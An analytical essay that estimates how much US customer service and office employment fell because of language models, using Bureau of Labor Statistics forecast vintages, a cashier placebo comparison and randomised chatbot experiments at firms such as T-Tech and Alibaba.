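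In Bessen's figures, 100 branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, and 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859. If banks opened the extra 43 branches only because of cash machines, the machines reduced employment by 141 jobs. But Congress also removed most limits on opening branches across state lines in 1994, and banks may have wanted more branches for that reason alone. If they would have opened all 43 without cash machines and kept 20 tellers in every branch, they would have employed 2,860 people, which means the machines eliminated about 1,000 jobs. The true figure is probably between these, but the employment totals aren't enough to determine it.

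Teller jobs declined later. US banks employed about 600,000 tellers by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and 502,700 in 2016, according to the careers site CareerPlanner. In its handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a loss of 44,700 jobs, or 13%, from 2025 to 2035, which implies that there were about 340,000 tellers in 2025. In an earlier edition, it attributed the decline to online and mobile banking. Customers who can deposit a cheque by phone visit branches less, and banks had been closing branches even though cash machines had made them cheaper to run.

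Anyone who extended the growth in teller jobs from 1985 to 2002 would have expected roughly 566,000 tellers in 2025, over 200,000 too many. Nothing in the employment figures from the cash machine years indicated that teller jobs would later fall. An analyst could have predicted the fall only by asking what would happen if banks stopped opening branches.

### Typists

Typing jobs came closest to a steady decline. The number of full-time word processors and typists in the United States fell from 282,000 in 2000 to 183,000 in 2006, or about 7% a year, according to *Employed full time*, a series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. But the count rose from 255,000 in 2001 to 270,000 in 2003, so an analyst with data for only those years would have found the occupation growing by almost 3% a year. The figures come from a household survey, so the count for a small occupation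 can rise or fall by chance.

Several technologies affected this one employment trend. In *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* (2004), the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed advances in computers, optical scanning and voice recognition, along with the growth of electronic business. Scanning a printed page avoids the need to retype it, and voice recognition can avoid the need to type up a dictated letter. These technologies remove different parts of a typist's work at different times, but the employment figures show the losses combined.

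By 2021 only 46,100 word processors and typists remained, according to official figures in Business Insider, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* gives 40,400 for 2025. These totals can't be compared directly with those from the survey of full-time workers, but they fell by about 3% a year while language models were spreading, less than half the rate of decline in the early 2000s. By then, the occupation may have had little work left that any software could easily take over.

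Forecasters had trouble telling these occupations apart. In *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected similar losses over the decade for tellers (59,000 jobs) and typists (57,000). Teller jobs held up until about 2010, but the number of full-time typists had already fallen by 99,000 by 2006. Much of the work in both jobs would have counted as routine under the task model. The model can be used to identify work that employers can automate, but not to predict when they will automate it or whether customers will want more of the service once it is cheaper.

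### Would the decline have stopped without new AI?

The typists' case illustrates the main objection to subtracting a trend. If the number of typists kept falling because scanning and voice recognition followed word processing, then the rate of decline depended on how often useful new tools arrived. Language models may be the next such tool. If so, an analyst who extends the old trend includes the effect of new AI in the baseline, subtracts it, and concludes that the AI did little.

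A hypothetical office shows how large the error can be. It buys a new tool every two years, and each tool removes 20 jobs in its first year, 30 in its second, 30 in its third, 20 in its fourth and none after that. Because the tools' effects overlap, the office loses 50 jobs every year. Then the makers of these older tools run out of ideas for new ones, so the office buys a language model instead, and a better one two years later. Each model removes jobs on the same schedule as the older tools.

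| Year after buying the first language model | Jobs removed by the last older tool | Jobs removed by language models | Total | Left for AI after subtracting the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The zeros are correct as estimates of the change in pace, since the pace has not changed. They are badly wrong as estimates of deployment impact, because the office lost 200 jobs over the four years and would have lost only 50 without language models.

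The Bureau of Labor Statistics' assumption about the pace of technology has the same consequence. A forecast based on it already allows for new inventions arriving at the usual rate, even if nobody yet knows what they will be. Comparing actual employment with such a forecast can show whether AI has been more disruptive than new technology usually is, but not how many jobs would exist if companies had only the software of 2022.

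### What the older tools had left to automate

The objection is strongest in the invented office because the example assumes that older tools could not take over any more work. If another scanner would have removed as many jobs as the language model did, the right estimate of the model's effect would be zero. The size of the error depends on how much work older tools could still have taken over. Some companies had not adopted them, and others were not using them for every task that follows explicit rules.

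If an invention is adopted slowly, the job losses it causes can continue long after it appears. In 1940, 40% of Bell's telephones still had no dial. Photographic processing is a clearer example, though it isn't office work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 86,300 people in this occupation in 2004, when digital cameras were already replacing film, 28,800 in 2014 and 9,200 in 2023, a decline of 10% to 12% a year throughout. The Bureau predicted a decline before it appeared in the employment data, but it forecast a loss of 24% from 2004 to 2014, and the actual loss was 67%.

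When the Bureau prepares its forecasts, it asks whether a technology's effect will probably continue as more employers adopt it, or shrink because employers already have most of the benefit. Several kinds of evidence are relevant to this question for office work before ChatGPT.

The most direct way to estimate how long an older automation trend would have continued is to audit the work that remained before a company installed a language model. An evaluator can sample the staff's tasks and identify those a programmer could have written rules for. If a company with 1,000 clerks is losing 50 clerk jobs a year to automation, and the sample indicates that only 100 clerks' worth of work follows such rules, the old trend could have lasted at most two more years at that rate. It might have ended sooner because some tasks are too rare to be worth automating, just as mechanical telephone switching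 was not worth installing in a small town.

Adoption figures for the older tools are also useful if they run up to the release of ChatGPT. A tool that was still spreading in 2022 would probably have gone on removing jobs. If nearly every employer already had it, further losses would have had to come from upgrades. A slowdown in the percentage rate of job losses before 2022 would also suggest that the older tools' effect was fading. In photographic processing, the percentage rate did not slow between the first and second periods, even though annual losses fell from 5,750 jobs to about 2,200, because fewer jobs remained.

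An even better comparison would be a group of offices that kept their older tools after 2022 and did not adopt language models, as Lowell kept its operators. If their staff kept shrinking at the old rate, the trend did not need new AI. If their staff numbers levelled off while those of adopters kept falling, the objection is right. But offices without language models may have had less to automate in the first place, as small telephone exchanges did. Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for city size and checked that employment trends were similar in both groups of cities before the switch. A comparison of offices would need similar checks.

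Evidence from after 2022 can also mislead. Suppose that software companies stopped improving their rule-based chatbots that year. They may have stopped because investing in language models offered a better return, rather than because rule-based chatbots had reached their limit. In that case, without language models they would have spent at least some of that money on the older products, and some of the trend would have continued.

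Without any of this evidence, an analyst can still report a range. The invented company's support staff had been shrinking by 3% a year. If that whole trend would have continued, the AI agent accounts for about 31 of the lost jobs. If older tools could have sustained only half of the trend, the agent accounts for about 45, and if the trend would have stopped altogether, 60. These figures assume that automation caused the whole earlier trend. If part of it came from moving jobs abroad, and the company would have kept moving them, that part stays in the baseline regardless of what the older software could do.

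## Has customer service employment left the path expected before ChatGPT?

An official forecast made before a technology arrived can serve as a baseline for what would have happened without it, because the forecasters could not adjust it to fit later events. For customer service in the United States, the best such baseline is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment forecast. In 2025 the country had 2,666,000 customer service representatives, about 160,000 to 270,000 fewer than forecasts from around the time of ChatGPT's release implied. Roughly half, and perhaps most, of that shortfall arose between 2024 and 2025. But the number of cashiers also fell below its forecast, and language models do not do checkout work, so a shortfall alone does not show an effect of new AI.

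### How the Bureau forecasts an occupation

The Bureau issues a new ten-year forecast every year. Each edition is a forecast vintage, identified by its date. The Bureau prefers the word "projections". Its *Employment Projections* (2022) explains that they describe what it expects under stated assumptions, and that actual figures will differ if those assumptions are wrong.

In November 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics described the method behind its 2021–31 edition. It first projects the population and the labour force. A model of the whole economy then gives total output and employment, which the Bureau divides among 295 industries. Finally, it estimates what share of each industry's workers will be in each of 832 occupations:

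jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share of them)

Suppose insurers employ a million people, and 10% of them are customer service representatives. If the Bureau expects insurers to employ 1.1 million people in ten years but representatives' share to fall to 9%, it will forecast 99,000 representatives, 1,000 fewer than now. Better phone menus and moving calls abroad both lower the share, so the forecast includes both trends but doesn't give a separate figure for each.

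The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year of its forecast and does not try to predict recessions or booms. A recession can therefore push employment below the forecast without any new technology.

In its January 2026 overview of the 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics repeated its assumption that technology will keep changing at its past pace, and added that its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change". It adjusts its models for a particular technology only when its research gives a clear idea of the effect on jobs. In the 2010s it chose not to adjust for self-driving trucks, despite much speculation about them. It later noted that the number of heavy truck drivers had grown from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

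The Bureau released the 2021–31 edition in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, but the forecast allowed for some AI. In its November account, the Bureau wrote that improvements such as "AI-based virtual assistants" increased the potential to displace customer service representatives. At the time, these assistants were mostly rule-based chatbots and speech systems that companies already used.

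### Six editions of the same forecast

The Bureau began to forecast a decline in customer service before ChatGPT and before the pandemic could have influenced its starting figures.

| Edition | Jobs in the first year | Forecast change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–26 | 2,784,500 | +5% |
| 2019–29 | | −2% |
| 2021–31 | | −4% |
| 2022–32 | 2,982,900 | −5% |
| 2024–34 | 2,814,000 | −5% |
| 2025–35 | 2,666,000 | −5% |

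The first three rows come from careers sites that reprint the Bureau of Labor Statistics' text: CareerPlanner for 2016–26, MyFuture for 2019–29, and Truity's *Customer Service Representative* for 2021–31. Contact Center Pipeline's *The Future* gives the 2022–32 forecast, a fall from 2.98 million to 2.82 million. The latest figures are in the Bureau's handbook.

In the 2016–26 edition, the Bureau expected call centres to add jobs. Three editions later, it expected a small decline because companies were automating more of the work, and it mentioned internet self-service. The forecast fell from +5% to −2%, a larger change than any since. The Bureau had already forecast a decline with these older tools in mind, so a forecast of decline in the editions from 2022 onwards need not be a response to language models.

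The last three percentages are the same after rounding, but the Bureau starts each edition from its latest count, which fell by 316,900 between 2022 and 2025. That is almost twice the 162,700 jobs that the 2022–32 edition expected the occupation to lose in ten years. The forecast endpoint has also fallen, from about 2,820,000 jobs in the 2022–32 edition to 2,524,100 in the 2025–35 edition.

The handbook's explanation for the decline has also changed little. For 2025–35, it attributes the decline to self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, and says that better technology will "gradually" let automated systems do more. The January 2026 overview says AI will probably limit demand for some office workers, including customer service representatives. Neither document estimates how many of the jobs lost since 2022 were lost to AI.

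### How large is the shortfall?

The Bureau forecasts only the final year of each decade, so an analyst has to assume how employment gets there. The simplest assumption is a straight line. Three of the ten years in the 2022–32 edition had passed by 2025, so three tenths of the expected loss should have happened:

2,982,900 − (0.3 × 162,700) ≈ 2,934,000 expected in 2025

2,934,000 − 2,666,000 = 268,000 fewer than expected

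Employment is about 9% below the forecast. The occupation lost 317,000 jobs in those three years, compared with a forecast loss of 49,000.

This baseline does not strictly predate ChatGPT, because the Bureau published the 2022–32 edition in 2023. The later date has little effect on the slope. The 2021–31 edition, published in 2022, projected a 4% loss over the decade, one percentage point less than this baseline. Using that rate would raise expected employment in 2025 by only 13,000, to about 2,947,000.

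The starting level matters much more. The 2021–31 edition is the last one published before ChatGPT, and the Bureau warned that 2021 was an unusual starting year. Average employment in 2021 was still well below its pre-pandemic level, and much of the recovery came in the first half of 2022. A path that starts in 2021 is therefore probably lower than one that starts in 2022.

The size of the shortfall depends on how many customer service representatives there were in 2021. Growth in total US employment gives a rough estimate. Total employment rose 3.9%, from 158.3 million in 2021 to 164.4 million in 2022. If customer service grew at the same rate, it had about 2,872,000 jobs in 2021. Four tenths of a 4% decline is 1.6%, so the expected number for 2025 is about 2,826,000. The shortfall is then 160,000 jobs, or 5.7%. Each 1% error in the 2021 estimate changes the shortfall by about 28,000 jobs.

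Other baselines give other answers.

| Baseline | Expected in 2025 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of 2002–22 continues | 3,186,000 | 520,000 |
| 2022–32 edition | 2,934,000 | 268,000 |
| 2016–26 edition | 2,907,000 | 241,000 |
| 2021–31 edition, with the estimated start | 2,826,000 | 160,000 |
| 2024–34 edition | 2,799,000 | 133,000 |

The first row assumes the occupation kept growing by a little over 2% a year. It is the weakest of the five because by 2020 the Bureau had stopped expecting growth. If an analyst attributed all 520,000 missing jobs to AI, the estimate would include a slowdown that forecasters had expected even without AI.

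The 2024–34 edition, in the last row, has the opposite fault because it starts two years after ChatGPT's release. Any jobs that language models removed in those years are already missing from its starting employment figure, so an analyst can use it to measure only what happened after 2024.

The editions published just before and just after ChatGPT's release are the most useful. The choice between them depends on whether 2021 or 2022 was closer to normal. If employment was depressed in 2021, a path starting that year understates how many workers employers would have needed in 2025, while a path starting in 2022 overstates the number if employers had hired too many people by then.

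### Would the same method find a gap where AI had no effect?

A placebo test runs the same analysis on a group that the technology could not have affected. If the analysis still finds an effect, that effect must come from something else. Cashiers are a reasonable choice, since most of their job is to scan goods and take payment in a shop.

DeZarn and colleagues report a forecast that cashier employment would fall from 3,371,600 in 2021 to 3,036,000 in 2031, mainly because of online sales, digital payment and self-checkout. At a steady rate of decline, about 3,237,000 jobs would have remained in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives 3,106,300, which is 131,000 or 4.0% fewer. Employment of retail sales supervisors was 3.7% below its forecast path.

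So a shortfall of around 4% can occur without language models. If every occupation had fallen that far short for general reasons, those reasons would account for about 114,000 of the 160,000 jobs missing from customer service. That would leave 46,000 for AI and anything else specific to customer service. This calculation uses the 2021–31 edition for both occupations. The cashiers' 4% can't be subtracted from the 9% in the 2022–32 edition because the two figures have different starting years.

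But the cashiers' shortfall could be due to shoppers who moved online during the pandemic and stayed there. Before the 2021–31 edition, the Bureau had estimated how the pandemic might alter its 2019–29 forecasts. Its chart of *Projected percent change in employment, by selected service-providing occupations, 2019–29* shows cashier employment falling by 7.4% in the main forecast, 14.2% if the pandemic had a moderate lasting impact and 19.8% if the impact was strong. The same shift to online shopping might even have created work in customer service, since online shoppers cannot ask questions at the till.

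If the trouble was confined to retail, it would have affected only the 15% of customer service representatives who worked for retailers in 2025. A 4% shortfall in that group comes to about 17,000 jobs, which would leave 143,000 of the 160,000 unexplained. The right deduction is probably between 17,000 and 114,000, and the two retail occupations are not enough to narrow that range.

Total employment has grown faster since 2021 than the Bureau projected. The Bureau expected 166.5 million jobs in 2031, which implies 161.5 million in 2025 if growth followed a straight line, but there were already 170.3 million that year. Weak general demand for workers is therefore a poor explanation for the shortfall in customer service. A straight line from 2021 is also a limited benchmark, because recovery from the pandemic added many jobs in the first year or two.

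### How far off are forecasts for other office jobs?

The Bureau was already forecasting steep declines in the oldest routine office jobs before ChatGPT. It now expects word processors and typists to lose 34% of their jobs by 2035, and telephone operators nearly 28%, almost the same rates of decline as in its 2021–31 edition.

The table compares that edition with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts for 2025–35. It also shows how many jobs a straight line from 2021 implies for 2025 and how many the Bureau found.

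| Occupation | Forecast 2021–31 | Forecast 2025–35 | Expected in 2025 | Found in 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | −38.2% | −34.4% | 39,100 | 40,400 | +3% |
| Data entry keyers | −24.7% | −25.5% | 140,500 | 131,800 | −6% |
| Telephone operators | −24.5% | −27.6% | 3,600 | 3,500 | −3% |
| Switchboard operators | −24.0% | −26.0% | 44,300 | 35,400 | −20% |
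| Telemarketers | −18.2% | −21.4% | 107,300 | 60,900 | −43% |
| Order clerks | −16.8% | −17.5% | 134,200 | 78,900 | −41% |

None of the forecast rates changed by more than four percentage points, and the forecast decline for typists became smaller. Given the Bureau's assumption about technology, its forecasts would stay much the same even if the pace had changed, at least until the change appeared in several years of data. The small revisions therefore don't show that language models made no difference to these jobs.

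The actual counts are more informative, and they vary widely by occupation. Typists did slightly better than the Bureau expected, although a language model can do much of their work. Telemarketers and order clerks lost almost half their jobs in four years. Both work largely by phone or with customers' orders, so new AI may have contributed. But in 2023, DeZarn and colleagues attributed the decline in telemarketing to web advertising, emails and text messages. A company that takes orders through its website also needs fewer order clerks, whether or not it uses a language model.

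Large forecast errors also occur in manual work. The 2021–31 forecast for people who grind and polish by hand implied about 14,900 jobs in 2025, but the Bureau found 10,800, or 28% fewer. Employment of underground loading machine operators was about 41% above its forecast path. Surveys can easily miscount occupations this small by chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the 6% to 9% shortfall in customer service, an occupation of almost three million people, but a forecast error still could.

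After three years, the 2021–31 forecast was very close for office work as a whole. It implied 19,323,000 office and administrative jobs in 2024, and the Bureau found 19,325,000. Errors for individual occupations cancelled out. For example, there were about 5% more executive secretaries than the forecast implied.

### When did customer service fall behind?

The 2024 count makes it possible to see when the shortfall appeared.

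| Year | Jobs found | Shortfall on the path from 2022 | Shortfall on the path from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,982,900 | 0 | |
| 2024 | 2,814,000 | 136,000 | 24,000 |
| 2025 | 2,666,000 | 268,000 | 160,000 |

By 2024, customer service employment was already well below the path that starts from 2022, but less than 1% below the path that starts from the estimate for 2021, much like office work in general.

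In the third year, the shortfall grew by between 130,000 and 140,000 jobs on both the 2021 and 2022 paths. The occupation lost 148,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025, or 5.3%, after losing about 2.9% a year in the previous two years. The 2024–34 edition had projected a loss of 153,700 jobs over the whole decade, and nearly that many were lost in the first year. Because the third-year result is similar on both paths, it is the strongest sign in the official data that something changed.

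The Bureau's survey of employers shows a similar fall of 4.8% between May 2024 and May 2025. This only weakly confirms the fall, because the Bureau uses the same survey to work out how many people in each industry hold each job. The forecast tables also include self-employed people, so the two totals need not match.

The survey also makes the timing less certain. It pools employers' responses from about three years, so the Bureau's estimate of each industry's mix of jobs is always partly out of date. Suppose an industry has 110 customer service representatives in one year and 100 in each of the next three. A simple three-year average is 103.3 in the third year and 100 in the fourth, so it falls by 3% even though employment didn't change between those years. The Bureau's method is more sophisticated than a simple average, but some of the fall in 2025 could still reflect jobs that employers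 cut in 2023 or 2024. Pooling can also understate a recent drop, so the true fall in 2025 could instead have been steeper than the estimate.

A change in how the Bureau classifies occupations also weakens comparisons with years before 2021. Dubina, Kim, Rolen and colleagues (2020) note in *Projections overview and highlights, 2019–29* that the Bureau was then using a hybrid of its 2010 and 2018 classification systems. The counts for 2022, 2024 and 2025 avoid this problem, but the shortfall of 241,000 against the 2016–26 path does not.

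Employers could have made cuts this large with few layoffs. The Bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives from 2025 to 2035, all to replace people who retire or change occupations. If a similar number of openings arose in 2024–25, employers could have removed 148,000 jobs by leaving about half of those openings unfilled. A lack of layoff announcements is therefore weak evidence that customer service employment is stable.

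### Could the end of the pandemic boom explain it?

During the pandemic, people did more of their shopping and banking from home, and many companies needed more customer service staff. If employers hired for a surge in demand that later faded, some of the decline after 2022 would have happened without new AI.

The 2016–26 forecast gives a rough measure of the surge. Assuming the same change in jobs each year, it implied about 2,866,000 jobs in 2022, 117,000 fewer than the actual number. If all of those extra jobs were temporary, the shortfall on the path from 2022 shrinks from 268,000 to 151,000, close to the 160,000 on the path from 2021. The similar results lend some support to both figures, but both rest on rough assumptions. The 2016–26 forecast may have been too low, in which case the 117,000 jobs were not a temporary surplus. The new classification could also have moved people into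 or out of the occupation.

Overhiring in 2021 and 2022 only partly explains the timing of the losses. Companies that had hired too many people would presumably have started cutting back soon afterwards, which could account for the losses up to 2024, but the largest loss came a year later. Pooling survey data might make the decline appear later than it happened, though probably not by enough to make the third year the worst by such a margin.

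Total US employment did not collapse either. It grew from 164.4 million in 2022 to 170.0 million in 2024, then to 170.3 million in 2025. Growth had almost stopped by 2025, and a hiring slowdown may reduce employment in customer service more than in most occupations because so many of its workers leave each year. Even so, customer service employment fell by 5.3% while total employment rose slightly.

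### Could the jobs have moved abroad?

The Bureau's forecasts already include the usual rate of offshoring. DeZarn and colleagues list outsourcing and technology among the reasons for the decline in office work. Offshoring can therefore explain the shortfall only if it sped up.

US figures can't show whether customer service employment left the path expected before ChatGPT, but a worldwide count can help, because offshoring alone would leave it about the same. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates that call centre employment worldwide grew until December 2023 and then fell by 5.3%.

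The worldwide decline is better evidence of automation than the US decline, but it isn't conclusive. Worldwide employment can also fall when demand returns to normal after a boom, and the pandemic boom extended beyond the United States. The workforce data may also cover some countries better than others. If a company moved 100 jobs from a well-covered country to a poorly covered one, and the data captured only 60 of the new workers, it would show a loss of 40 jobs even though the total had not changed.

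The worldwide peak came 13 months after ChatGPT's release. New AI could plausibly take that long to affect employment, because a company has to choose a system, connect it to customers' accounts and test it before reducing its staff. But other causes could also explain the timing, and the older tools were still spreading during those months.

Among countries that take calls for foreign companies, customer service employment has continued to grow in the Philippines but has fallen in Jamaica. Both have English-speaking workforces that serve US customers. If language models were removing the same share of work everywhere and nothing else was changing, employment would have fallen in both countries.

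The Philippines may have gained more work from abroad than it lost to automation. If foreign companies moved 100 call centre jobs to a country and AI removed 60 jobs there, employment would rise by 40, and the national total would not show the 60 losses. The growth in the Philippines therefore doesn't rule out a substantial effect of AI, but it suggests that offshoring continued while US employment fell. Jamaica's losses are no easier to interpret, because clients may have automated the work or moved it to another country.

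### How much room is left for new AI?

Customer service employment is about 160,000 jobs below the path projected from 2021, which leaves out much of the 2022 hiring surge. Comparing it with cashier employment reduces the unexplained shortfall to between 46,000 and 143,000 jobs. These figures also include any jobs lost to faster offshoring or to faster-than-usual improvements in phone menus, websites and apps, so they are not estimates of how many jobs language models removed.

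New AI is the best explanation for the losses of 2024–25. They came after companies had had time to install language models, they were far larger than the Bureau's forecast of steady decline implied, and the worldwide count was shrinking too. The end of the boom better explains the losses before 2024. Offshoring probably contributed throughout, but it can't explain a fall in the worldwide count unless that count is badly incomplete.

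The shortfall could also be smaller than the full effect of new AI. The 2021–31 forecast already included a 1.6% loss of jobs in the occupation by 2025, and companies may have used language models to make some of those cuts. How many of those cuts to attribute to new AI depends on what language models could do that existing phone menus and chatbots could not.

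## How much does a new model add to the tools a company already had?

A company that adds a language model to its customer service usually already has phone menus, help pages and perhaps a chatbot, and these tools would have kept answering customers without the model. The counterfactual baseline is therefore what the old tools would have done with the same customers in the same weeks. Comparing the model with no automation overstates its effect, because the comparison includes work the old tools were already doing.

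### From 40% to 60%

Suppose a company's old chatbot has a containment rate of 40%, and a new one built on a language model reaches 60%. The company could truthfully announce that AI now handles 60% of its contacts, but the gain over the old chatbot is only 20 percentage points. At a constant 1,000 contacts a week, staff receive 400 instead of 600.

But the number may change. To find out, the company randomly splits its customers into two equal groups and gives each group one of the chatbots for a week.

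| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Ended without a person | 400 | 660 |
| Reached a person | 600 | 440 |
| Customers who gave up without an answer | 50 | 100 |

Customers in the new chatbot's group make 100 extra contacts. In 60 of them, customers return because the chatbot did not solve their problem the first time. The other 40 are questions that nobody would have bothered to ask a person. Containment is still 60%, but the total is larger, so staff receive 160 fewer contacts than with the old chatbot, rather than 200 fewer.

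Another 50 customers give up, and the software counts their abandoned chats as contained. These chats reduce the staff's workload, but the new chatbot did not answer them. The chatbot has taken over about 110 contacts that staff used to resolve, a sixth of the 660 the company could advertise.

The old system also left customers without answers, so only the increase in failures counts against the new one. Human staff also leave customers without answers. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that 38% of chats with human staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba led to another contact about the same issue within three days. An analyst who subtracts every repeat contact from the new chatbot's total but none from the old one's will underestimate the gain.

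### Tests against an existing chatbot

A recent experiment at the technology company T-Tech had almost the same design. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent with T-Tech's existing chatbot, which followed 20 predefined scenarios. The agent answers questions about referral programmes, which reward customers for inviting friends. For eight days the company randomly assigned customers to one of the two systems, and each system handled more than 17,500 conversations.

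The old chatbot closed 63.3% of its conversations without a person, and the new agent closed 80.8%. The gain was 17.5 points, less than a quarter of what one might infer from the new agent's rate alone. Repeat contacts did not offset this gain, since 28.9% of the new agent's customers came back within two days, compared with 34.1% of the old chatbot's. The difference in return rates narrowed to about 3 points after five days, so some customers may only have come back later.

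The share of conversations that reached a person fell by almost half, from 36.7% under the old chatbot to 19.2% under the new agent. Staff time per conversation, averaged over all conversations, fell by only 34%. Dividing average staff time by the share that reached a person shows that staff spent about 299 seconds on each conversation they received under the old chatbot and 376 under the new agent. The new agent probably handled the quicker conversations itself, as phone menus did before it.

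Similar increases in containment can also save different amounts of work. In an earlier trial, Stoianov and colleagues compared several versions of the agent with the old chatbot. One version raised containment by 18.9 points and cut staff time per customer by 27%. Another, trained partly to imitate the form of human replies, raised containment by 15.3 points but cut staff time per customer by only 11%.

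The experiment measured the effect of the whole new system, not just the language model. T-Tech had also revised the written rules that the agent consults, and the old chatbot might have closed some of the gap with better information. The agent had one search tool that the old chatbot lacked, but used it in only 2% of conversations, so the tool can account for at most 2 percentage points of the gain.

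After the experiment, the agent's weekly average containment ranged from 84.4% to 87.8%. A before-and-after comparison with the old chatbot's 63.3% would put the gain at 21 to 24.5 points, compared with 17.5 points in the experiment. Some of that difference could come from a change in what customers were asking, an explanation that random assignment had ruled out during the test.

Alibaba found a much smaller gain in August 2024. On its Taobao marketplace, a rule-based chatbot dealt with customers first, and staff answered whatever it could not resolve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied what happened when Alibaba put an AI agent between the chatbot and the staff. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent, while 345 others answered all their chats themselves.

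Only 5.8% of the chats that the old chatbot had passed on were standard enough for the agent to attempt. The agent finished, without human help, 35% of those it took, which implies about 2% of all the chats passed on. The average length of all chats fell by 3.2%, and repeat contacts did not change detectably. In the chats open to the agent, customers' ratings fell by 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

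When the agent failed, it created extra work. Chats it had to hand over for technical reasons took 19% longer than similar chats that a person handled from the start. If the customer had become frustrated, they took 41% longer. But the supervising workers became slightly faster on chats that didn't involve the agent, and their ratings on those chats improved, probably because they had more attention to spare. An analyst who looked only at the agent's own chats would miss this benefit.

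The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between their results to better models. T-Tech's agent covered one narrow subject, while Alibaba's handled the cases a large marketplace's chatbot had left unresolved. But models have improved a lot since August 2024, so the 2% is a poor guide to what such an agent could finish now.

Some companies are replacing one system built on language models with another. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change at Airbnb. The new system uses the same class of large model as before, but only to decide what to do, and a smaller model writes the replies to customers. In a randomised test, the new system sent fewer messages suggesting or announcing a transfer to a person. One type fell from 9.6% of responses to 2.5%, and the other from 5.6% to 3.1%. However, the number of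 customers who reached staff stayed about the same. The share who solved their problem without staff rose by an estimated 5 points, but the margin of error ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise.

Airbnb's test compares two systems that both use new AI, so it can't show how much either adds to menus and rule-based chatbots. If a company's first language model raised containment by 15 points and a later upgrade added 5 more, a test of the upgrade would measure only those 5 points. To measure the full 20-point gain directly, the company would have to keep some customers on the old chatbot throughout.

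*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) compares 1,508 conversations with a new customer service agent and 1,508 with an older system. Reviewers judged 89.5% of the new agent's conversations accurate and 79.0% of the older system's. But customers weren't randomly assigned. They reached the two systems through different entry points and may have brought different questions, so the paper treats the 10.5-point gap as descriptive rather than as the effect of the new agent.

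Even a modest new system can produce a large gain when the old one did almost nothing. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven experiments at a large online retailer. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions raised sales by 16.3%, but the control group got only an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales rose by 2% to 3% when the retailer added language models to its existing search engine and product descriptions. These are different tasks, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap, but the 16.3% figure doesn't apply to a retailer that already has a working chatbot.

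### Language models that assist staff

Companies also use language models to help staff answer customers, which can reduce the number of staff they need without changing the containment rate. The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers 5,172 support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. Based on each conversation, the tool suggested replies and links to technical documents, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

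The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, so these workers were using a language model about two years before ChatGPT came out. If many companies had done the same, employment trends from before November 2022 would already include some effect of new AI. Few companies probably did, because the tool was expensive at the time.

Workers got the tool at different times, even within the same team. Each had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences, with workers who did not yet have the tool or never got it as the comparison group. Their equation is:

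y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of issues that worker i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ_t captures whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α_i captures lasting differences between workers. AI_it is 1 once a worker has the tool and 0 before, and β is the effect of the tool. X_it is the worker's experience in months, γ is the effect of that experience, and ε_it is what remains unexplained.

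The estimate depends heavily on which of these the comparison allows for.

| Comparison | Issues resolved per hour | Apparent effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the tool against workers who never got it | 2.5 against 1.7 | +47% |
| The first group before and after | 2.0, then 2.5 | +25% |
| Allowing for month and location | +0.47 | +23.9% |
| Also allowing for individual workers and their experience | +0.30 | +15.2% |

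The first comparison is the worst because the workers who got the tool were already faster than the others. The second avoids that problem but still counts ordinary learning as an effect of AI. New workers who never received the tool went from about 1.8 issues per hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute that kind of improvement to the tool for workers who received it during that time. The estimate in the last row removes both the usual gain from experience and any improvement in the company's older software that helped everyone equally.

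The method still assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Managers chose who trained first and might have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when each worker's team first got access, which individual performance was less likely to influence. That gave a larger effect, 0.55 issues per hour. Productivity also jumped in the first month of access, whereas a gradual trend would have produced a slower rise.

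New and less skilled workers gained the most. Those with less than a month's experience resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with over a year's experience saw no gain. Workers with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. A company with high staff turnover might therefore benefit more from the same software than one with low turnover.

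If every worker resolves 15.2% more issues per hour, the company can resolve the same number in about 13% fewer hours. It might cut staff by that much, or answer more questions, shorten the queue or hire more beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the company's demand for labour and say their study was not designed to measure effects on total employment or wages. A comparison of workers within one company also cannot detect jobs that other companies lose or gain.

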